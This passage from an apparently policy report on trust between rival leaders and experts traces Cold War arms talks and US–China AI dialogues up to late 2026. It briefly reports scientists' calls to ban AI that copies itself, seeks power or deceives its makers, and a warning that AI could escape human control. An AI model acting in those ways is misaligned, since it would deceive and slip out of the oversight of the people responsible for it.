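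During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments therefore agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline is useful even if the leaders don't trust each other, because they can ask about an alarming event before they respond to it.

Kennedy made a conciliatory speech at American University that month. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and announced new talks and the halt to atmospheric tests that admirers of GRIT often cite. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by any president since Franklin Roosevelt. Harriman and his Soviet and British counterparts agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks of talks in July, although Kennedy and Khrushchev never met again after Vienna.

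The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because the two governments could not agree on inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev had again offered two or three inspections a year, believing that American officials had indicated this would be enough. Kennedy replied that his negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. The misunderstanding arose from informal conversation and hurt the talks.

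Historians know more about what Kennedy and Khrushchev believed than about most rival leaders, because Kennedy secretly recorded meetings with his advisers and Soviet officials kept notes of Khrushchev's. These records contain clearer evidence of fear than of trust. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

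### Could shared fear replace friendship?

Kennedy and Khrushchev make an unusually close comparison because the same two men failed to agree in 1961 and succeeded in 1963 without becoming friends. Fear of a war neither could control is a good explanation for much of the change. In Kydd's terms, that fear would have lowered the trust threshold.

Both countries had also carried out large series of tests in 1961 and 1962, so they had less to lose by stopping. The public was worried about radioactive fallout, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Khrushchev had removed his missiles and Kennedy had kept an unwritten promise, which gave each leader some reason for calculative trust in the other. Fear may have led to that first exchange, and the way both sides carried it out may have made the next one easier.

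Fear did not have the same effect everywhere. The wars between Egypt and Israel gave both countries a reason to settle, but India and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 did not prevent Pakistan's attack at Kargil. Pakistani planners seem to have expected nuclear weapons to deter India from a wider war, which made a limited attack look safer. A shared danger helps when both sides think restraint will reduce it, but a side that expects the danger to restrain only its opponent may take more risks.

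### Choosing cases by their outcome

Historians remember these pairs largely because of how things turned out. Rival leaders who disliked each other and signed nothing get less attention, although there are probably many of them. The table below therefore shows that all four outcomes occur, but not how often they occur or whether trust makes agreement more likely.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge trust between leaders. If Hitler had kept his word, historians might now quote Chamberlain's letter as an example of insight. If the Kargil attack had not happened, few people would ask what Sharif knew. Researchers can reduce this bias by judging trust only from documents written before the outcome and by drawing cases from a full list of meetings instead of picking famous ones.

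| | Agreement that held for years | No agreement, or one that soon failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs of personal trust** | Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 to 1988 | Vajpayee and Sharif, 1999; Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938 (on Chamberlain's side only); Trump and Kim, 2018 to 2019 (professed, probably not bonded) |
| **Little personal trust** | Sadat and Begin, 1977 to 1979; Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1962 to 1963 | Kennedy and Khrushchev on Berlin and nuclear tests, 1961 |

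## Envoys and scientists who built ties across rival blocs

Heads of government seldom spend more than a few days a year with any one rival. Envoys and scientists can work with the same counterparts for a decade, which gives them far more chances to learn who keeps promises. But they can't commit their countries to anything, so the trust they build matters only if it changes what more powerful people do.

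### Nitze and Kvitsinsky in the woods

Paul Nitze led the American delegation to the talks on intermediate-range missiles that began in Geneva in November 1981. He was in his mid-seventies and had helped shape American nuclear policy since the 1940s. The Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, was about 30 years younger. By July 1982 they had been meeting twice a week for more than eight months and knew each other well, though Time magazine called them "not precisely friends". The talks had stalled. Reagan would cancel the planned American missiles only if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, and Moscow had refused this offer, which officials called the zero option.

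Nitze looked for a compromise on his own. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes four papers he wrote without clearing them with the White House or the State Department. They began with the case for a package deal and ended with fifteen possible elements of one. He assumed that Moscow would never accept the zero option. In mid-July he and Kvitsinsky went for a walk outside Geneva, sat on a pile of felled trees and went through the papers.

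Under their plan, each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet launchers would have carried SS-20 ballistic missiles with three warheads each, and the American launchers four slow cruise missiles each. The United States would have given up the Pershing II, a fast and accurate missile that Soviet leaders feared could destroy their command posts. In return, Moscow would have stopped counting British and French weapons against the American total.

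The plan nearly survived in Washington. Thomas Graham, a member of Nitze's delegation, told an oral history project on American diplomacy (ADST, 2016) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff liked the plan at first and that Reagan was "positively inclined" towards it. Then Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who had been out of town, had his boss, Caspar Weinberger, ask for a second meeting and attack the plan there. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "just an inveterate problem solver".

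Some of the objections had substance. Richard Boverie of the National Security Council staff warned that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions and that other officials might follow his example. Peter Swiers of the State Department pointed out that the SS-20s were mobile and easy to hide. If the treaty allowed some of them, nobody could be sure of the total, whereas under a complete ban a single sighting would prove a violation. He also thought the European allies, who had backed the zero option at American insistence, would stop relying on Washington if it abandoned them.

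Accounts differ on how the plan failed. Graham recalled that neither man raised it again when the talks resumed. Edward Rowny, then a strategic arms negotiator, wrote in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow had turned it down before Washington did. He was "greatly relieved", because he thought giving up the Pershings would have ruled out a good treaty later. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls the Geneva talks "ritualized time-fillers" while both sides waited to see whether NATO would hold together and deploy its missiles. If that is right, no relationship between the negotiators could have produced a treaty in 1982.

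In March 1983 Reagan proposed an interim agreement that allowed both sides some missiles, although he kept the Pershing II. By then the United States had adopted Nitze's approach, though not his terms.

Nitze's relationship with Kvitsinsky ended badly that autumn. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* describes how Kvitsinsky telephoned late one night in November and asked for an urgent meeting, which they held in Geneva's botanical garden. Speaking on instructions, he said Moscow would accept equal cuts of 572 missiles on each side, the number NATO planned to deploy, if the United States proposed them. Nitze agreed to pass this on but doubted that Washington would turn a Soviet proposal into an American one. Days later, Soviet ambassadors told five West European governments that the proposal had been Nitze's, and he lost all respect for Kvitsinsky.

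The two men could explore a compromise in 1982 because either government could disown it. That deniability also let Moscow misreport a private conversation in 1983. Kvitsinsky was following orders, so the episode is poor evidence about his character, but even an honest envoy can protect his counterpart only as far as his government allows.

### Climate envoys between Washington and Beijing

Todd Stern, Barack Obama's climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, had the support of their superiors, which Nitze had lacked. They first worked together around the bitter Copenhagen conference of 2009 and met often in the years that followed. In 2014 Obama wrote to Xi Jinping suggesting that they announce their next climate targets together, and small teams negotiated in secret for months. That November, in Beijing, Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26% to 28% below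 their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

Both presidents had their own reasons to act. Smog had become a political problem in Chinese cities, and Obama was already preparing limits on emissions from power stations. The envoys' contribution is easier to see in the wording of the 2014 announcement. The United Nations climate treaty of 1992 gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in practice had meant a strict division between rich and poor countries. The announcement added "in light of different national circumstances", which made the division less strict without removing it. The Paris Agreement used the same words a year later.

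In 2021 Joe Biden made John Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought back Xie Zhenhua, whom Kerry had known for many years, as its own. That September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. The two envoys still surprised the Glasgow climate conference in November with a joint declaration. China promised a national plan on methane, and both countries promised a working group to speed up climate action in the 2020s.

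In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Three days later, China suspended climate talks with the United States, along with several military and police channels. The two countries' climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, stayed in touch informally, but formal talks resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali that November.

China's suspension of the climate meetings and the working group probably had little direct effect on emissions, because both countries continued their own climate policies. Biden signed the largest climate law in American history 11 days after the suspension, and in 2023 China installed about as much solar capacity as the whole world had in 2022. A pause in climate talks is less dangerous than a pause in arms control because neither country is threatening the other with climate change. If arms inspections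 had stopped for three months, the two sides might have had to prepare for the worst.

Kerry and Xie met again at the Sunnylands estate in California in November 2023. They backed tripling the world's renewable energy by 2030, agreed to start the working group from Glasgow, and promised that both countries' 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Both men left their posts within months, and in 2025 Donald Trump began to withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement. China still kept the promise, which Kerry and Xie's friendship had helped to produce. That September Xi Jinping announced a 2035 target with the agreed scope, though it was only a 7% to 10% cut from peak emissions. A United Nations conference had by then asked every country for targets of that scope, so China's target can't be credited to Sunnylands alone.

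### Scientists with a route to the leader

Scientists have less authority than envoys, but the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits some of them with changing Soviet policy. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces contacts between Soviet scientists and their Western colleagues from the 1950s to the end of the Cold War. Because very few people made decisions in Moscow, foreign ideas had few routes to them. But an idea that did reach the leader, usually through a scientist he listened to, could quickly become policy. In Washington, it was easier to get an idea heard, but many more people could block it.

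The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists first met in 1957, were the best known of these contacts. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influence on several arms treaties, including the partial test ban of 1963. The evidence for their influence on the test ban is mixed. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record underground explosions, so that fewer foreign inspectors would be needed. By December the idea had become a Soviet position, and Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such "black boxes" on Soviet soil. But the treaty did not cover underground tests, so it did not need the boxes.

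Pugwash may have had a slower effect on missile defence. In 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued at a conference in India that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most Soviet officials found it absurd to object to a defensive weapon, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said so when the American defence secretary made the same case in 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Evangelista thinks that Soviet scientists who had accepted the argument helped to persuade their leaders, who also had reason to fear an American system they could not match.

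The clearest case came under Gorbachev, who stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. The Reagan administration refused to follow, partly on the ground that it could not verify a ban. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Gorbachev. In May 1986 he reached an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to place seismic monitors near both countries' test sites. By July American seismologists were taking readings in Kazakhstan, close to the main Soviet site. The Soviet military disliked having them there, but Velikhov had Gorbachev's support.

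When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to turn off their instruments during the explosions. Their readings still showed how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which mattered for detecting small tests. Letting the Americans in was also a sign of Soviet sincerity, like the offer of inspections the following month, because an insincere government would have been less likely to do either.

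Its reception in the United States fits Evangelista's account. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest tests, and supporters could cite the monitors as proof that verification was possible. Reagan opposed the measure, and Congress dropped it shortly before he left for Reykjavik. In 1988, however, the two governments each measured one test at the other's site.

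### What scientists could not see

The international campaign eradicated smallpox, but it also shows how little scientists may learn about their colleagues' governments. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed global eradication in 1958, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967, and his government supplied money and staff. The last natural case occurred in 1977. In Kydd's terms, the trust threshold was very low, because neither country became weaker by vaccinating people in Africa and Asia, and teams in the field could check the results.

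During the same years, the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that the programme had stockpiled tonnes of the virus. The programme grew after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections. The Soviet doctors who worked with Henderson may have known nothing about it. Their colleagues were right to trust them with a vaccination campaign, but that trust was no reason to believe that the Soviet government had given up germ warfare.

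American and Russian weapons scientists gained access to each other's secret sites after the Soviet collapse. Siegfried Hecker, director of Los Alamos, first visited the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov in February 1992. Some of the scientists already knew one another from the joint measurements of 1988. They began with shared physics experiments, and from 1994 they worked on the fences, sensors and record-keeping that protect plutonium and uranium from theft. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a history he edited, Hecker gives much of the credit to personal trust. Money mattered too, because the Russian laboratories could barely pay their staff and the United States was covering much of the cost.

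Despite twenty years of friendship between the laboratories, Russia ended most of this work in late 2014, after its seizure of Crimea wrecked relations with Washington. The new sensors and fences stayed in place, much as the INF inspections had outlasted the goodwill between Reagan and Gorbachev.

Critics of Evangelista's account doubt that the scientists changed any leader's mind. Gorbachev chose his own advisers, and he may have listened to Velikhov because Velikhov recommended what he already wanted. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's argument about Soviet decline also applies here, since a government looking for a way out of the arms race will find experts to justify one. Evangelista holds that scientists need access to the leader to have influence, but that access is hard to separate from the leader's own sympathies. Many of the same scientists were meeting in the late 1970s, when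 their advice had much less effect. Missile defence is better evidence for his account than the seismic project, because Soviet leaders later accepted an idea they had at first opposed.

### Unofficial dialogues on AI

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI years before their governments opened formal talks on it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that two private foundations have funded the dialogue and that the teams have met in neutral countries.

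Participants credit shared interest rather than friendship with keeping the dialogue going. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes it as "sustained by mutual interest, not mutual trust". From the Chinese side, Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that declining mutual trust made progress halting between 2019 and 2024. Shared interest seems to have kept people coming without producing much progress.

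An early obstacle was that the two teams lacked common definitions of basic terms, so in August 2024 they published a glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". A glossary is useful to negotiators who have never met the people who wrote it, and it might have prevented a misunderstanding like the one between Kennedy and Khrushchev over the number of inspections.

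The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve scientists more than security experts. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton joined later, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Robert Trager, whose work on cheap talk appears earlier in this report. Company scientists have also signed IDAIS statements, including the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI at the Beijing meeting and an Anthropic researcher at the Venice meeting. The table draws on the organisers' summaries in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

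| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and rules to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
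| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that an international body could help to verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The requests have become more practical. In Beijing the scientists listed things that AI must never do. In the London text, which Tsinghua University has published in full, they ask governments to require pre-release testing of models with dangerous hacking abilities, and to put the rule into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also ask for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

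Several narrower dialogues run alongside these. In February 2026, American and Chinese participants in biosecurity talks issued the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). NTI also runs a dialogue on safeguards against the mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It plans to raise this dialogue to Track 1.5 and mentions an invitation to a forum hosted by China's defence ministry (NTI, 2026).

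Scott Singer convenes Track 2 meetings between American and Chinese AI experts for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, May 2026) proposed that the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks. Singer noted that the Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Laboratories that reach the same result separately don't have to take each other's word for it. But Singer would not have the two sides share everything, because knowledge of how to make a model reveal dangerous biology could itself do harm. Even scientists on friendly terms would have to withhold it from each other.

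Secrecy makes these meetings hard to evaluate. Before a closed Track 2 meeting in Thailand in May 2024, two American participants asked DefenseScoop (2024) to hold its story until afterwards to "protect the process". Fear also limits who attends. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers need to be able to take part without worrying about trouble travelling later. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, thinks that experts have already covered much of the technical ground and that the main obstacles are political.

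### Traces in official policy

The participants' best claim to influence concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. In a Brookings (2025) event transcript, a speaker said with pride that the Track 2 dialogue had already agreed on this. But American policy had required a human in the loop since 2022, and a year before the statement, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the White House wanted to discuss the subject with China. Any influence would therefore have been mostly on Chinese policy, and the Chinese records are closed.

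MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. If they are right, the dialogue could still have helped by showing officials in advance that the other side would agree. That would have been a much smaller effect than changing a government's mind, but it could have spared officials a public refusal.

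The evidence on "red lines" is weaker. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that senior Chinese officials met the scientists after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 and were enthusiastic about their statement. But China's premier, Li Qiang, had already called human control over AI a red line that January, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The officials may have liked the scientists' proposal because it resembled what their premier had said.

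Chinese leaders' concern about losing control of AI came later, and Chinese scientists could reach them more directly than foreign scientists could. Gao Wen, who had once led a Politburo study session on AI, wrote an early paper on catastrophic risks, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) found it unclear at first whether such worries had reached government deliberations. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025. In July he publicly warned that AI could escape control by improving itself, and Hinton met privately with Chinese officials, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. A year later Xi spoke of the danger himself, in what DigiChina's *Forum* calls his first known mention of it. The forum's contributors doubt he meant exactly what AI safety researchers mean by losing control.

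Evangelista would expect this sequence in a centralised state. In it, the foreign dialogues played at most an indirect role, through Chinese scientists who heard arguments there and repeated them at home. The country's new AI safety body, founded in early 2025, supports the same conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards the body as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophe, but thinks the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

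In 2026 official and unofficial positions converged on keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. The biosecurity statement in February and the London statement in April both asked governments to do this, and in May Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that official talks would have the same purpose. On 7 April Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, which MacCarthy and Schonander call the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. The London meeting opened ten days later, so the scientists and the officials were probably reacting to the same news, though the order of events also fits the scientists having influenced the officials.

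The most recent case is also the closest match between a proposal and what governments later did. On 12 May 2026 Xiao proposed that the two countries set up ways to communicate about AI incidents, as AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports. In early September she suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and later that month the governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Xiao represents Tsinghua in its dialogue with Brookings, so officials in both capitals could easily have heard the idea from the dialogue's participants. They could also have got it from the 1963 hotline or from other researchers who were proposing an AI hotline at the time. A document like Yakovlev's memorandum of February 1987, which passed private visitors' advice to the Soviet leadership, would be better evidence,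 but neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything comparable about AI.

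## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023. Xi Jinping has led China throughout. President Joe Biden was businesslike with him, while Biden's successor, Donald Trump, calls him a friend. If warmth between leaders helps rivals cooperate against a shared danger, Trump and Xi should have got further than Biden and Xi did. The comparison is rough, because AI systems were far more capable by 2026 and gave both governments stronger reasons to talk.

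The table separates what both governments reported from what only one side did.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | |
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first round of talks, with no joint statement | American concern about Chinese misuse of AI; Chinese complaints about chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
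| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing on AI | China: AI is a promising area for cooperation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the White House fact sheet | China: the leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI, which Trump and Bessent partly confirmed in interviews |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | White House: both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" |
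| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should stay in control of AI, in differing words | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans stay involved in major military decisions |

### Biden and Xi, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Their main achievement was agreeing to reopen several military channels that China had closed after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They also agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI at a summit in Britain, so each already knew that the other would publicly acknowledge them.

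Biden and Xi got to know each other in 2011, when each was his country's vice-president, and had spent more time together than most rival leaders do. But "we're not old friends," Biden told a reporter in 2021. "It's just pure business." After the Woodside meeting, another reporter asked whether he still thought Xi was a dictator, and he said he did. China's foreign ministry objected, but the AI talks went ahead six months later.

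The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, and the agencies that usually deal with AI only supported it. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, whereas the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Both sides called the meeting constructive, though the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about the controls.

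The two delegations had come to discuss different things, so more trust between them would probably not have helped much. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done, while the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments later agreed to a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office. In 2024, however, each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations.

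At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments published. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on a limit to what AI may do. The statement did not define human control, and neither side could inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. It also required little of either government, since both already intended to keep humans in charge.

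Biden's government kept competing throughout. It tightened its controls on AI chips four weeks before Woodside and again about two weeks after Lima.

### An earlier test of Trump and Xi's friendship

Trump was praising Xi long before the AI talks. In January 2020, days after the two countries signed a trade deal, he said in Davos that Xi was for China and he was for the United States, but otherwise "we love each other". That same week he publicly thanked Xi for his efforts against the new coronavirus. By mid-May more than 80,000 Americans had died, an election was approaching, and Trump was blaming China for the pandemic and saying he didn't want to speak to Xi. The friendship did not keep the two countries working together against a virus that threatened both.

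Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in six years. Caixin (2025) reported that they agreed to strengthen cooperation on trade, energy and global issues, and to stay in regular contact. AI safety was a minor subject. Geopolitechs calls Trump's government "relatively lukewarm" about a dialogue on AI in this period, when most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips. In December, Trump allowed the American chipmaker Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than it could previously export to China.

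### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Trump and Xi had spent nearly nine hours together and that the tone was mutually respectful (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat says Xi-Trump meeting fruitful*, 2026). At the state banquet, Trump thanked "President Xi, my friend" for a welcome "like none other" (transcript published by Senate Democrats, 2026).

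The governments' accounts of the visit differ on whether the leaders agreed to anything on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year and a new Board of Trade, but does not mention AI. Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

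Trump had sounded less committed in a Fox News interview quoted by Geopolitechs. He said that he and Xi had talked about safeguards, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". He also said he wanted some guardrails. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

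Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two sides' wider accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". The American government promoted deals, the Chinese government promoted a doctrine, and they meant different things by "stability". Such ambiguity can help leaders end a summit on good terms, but it is less useful for a dialogue on AI, which is partly meant to prevent misunderstandings.

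Meanwhile, the American government was treating China as a rival. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), an article about the visit, cited recent sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

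### Washington, September 2026

In May, Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took more than four months to start. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the two governments had not yet settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and that China expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. China now wanted technical rather than political talks, the reverse of its approach in Geneva.

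Officials finally discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led one team and Bessent led the other, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. The United States proposed a system for alerting the other side to incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

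Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that week and spoke of their "truly great friendship" (WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026)). The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their texts side by side. The texts are nearly identical, with two differences, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording.

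The American and Chinese accounts differ on the name. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and it named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's text calls them the AI Dialogue and uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the White House reported an agreement that China's text does not reflect, which is a reason for caution when only one side reports something more important.

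The two accounts also differ on the date of the next exchange. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says it will take place "in November 2026", while the White House says "by November 2026". An earlier meeting would satisfy the American wording.

Neither text specifies which agencies will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or how much each side must disclose. An annex to the 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment each government would supply, but in 2026 the leaders announced the channel first and left such details for later. Friendship between presidents can't supply the agencies that, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, each country needs to test models, define thresholds and authorise a response. The paper had warned that without such agencies the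 leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

China's text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

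Kratsios immediately set a limit on the dialogue, writing in a post that Stan quotes that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, the group of leading economies, not to regulate AI. Kratsios was ruling out the kind of AI governance that Beijing says it wants most, with the United Nations in the central role. This did not contradict the agreement, because a government can reject global rules and still exchange warnings with one rival.

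### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the next summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power.

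Xi welcomed Trump warmly despite the restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two men hugged. They talked for about an hour on 19 November. Trump said they were "never going to have a problem" as long as both were in charge.

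Trump and Xi disagreed openly about AI regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Xi said that both countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus*, 2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China has accepted this, it goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

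Bessent's account seems less firm than the Lima statement. Xi's remarks on AI, as Xinhua reported them, were general and did not mention military decisions. Bessent also gave two versions with different scope, since "any military decisions" would include a drone choosing a target and "major military actions" might not. The Lima statement required human control, but a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a long list of targets in a few seconds. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, and officials may have a more careful text.

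It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place as a separate session. The November summit covered AI, so both governments could say they had kept to the schedule. Bessent did not mention a meeting of experts in the post-summit remarks that AsiaOne reported.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), Trump confirmed in early December that Xi would come, and said that he greatly respected Xi and that the two understood each other very well. The known unresolved issues are mainly about trade. The two sides have yet to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

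### How much did the friendship contribute?

The timing suggests that new AI models did more than friendship to bring about the talks. Trump had been on good terms with Xi since Busan at the latest, but his government showed little interest in a dialogue on AI safety until the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. By 6 May, the two governments were considering an official dialogue led by Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fudan University cites. Trump arrived in Beijing a week later, so the plan existed before he and Xi spent their nine hours together. This fits Stein's observation that officials tend to prepare summit results in advance.

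Bessent named the same cause in the CNBC interview that Geopolitechs quotes. He described Mythos as a sudden jump in ability, said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google soon, and then turned to the talks with China. On the Chinese side, Xiao wrote in September that the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI made it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks. Such events would give even two governments that disliked each other a reason to want an incident channel.

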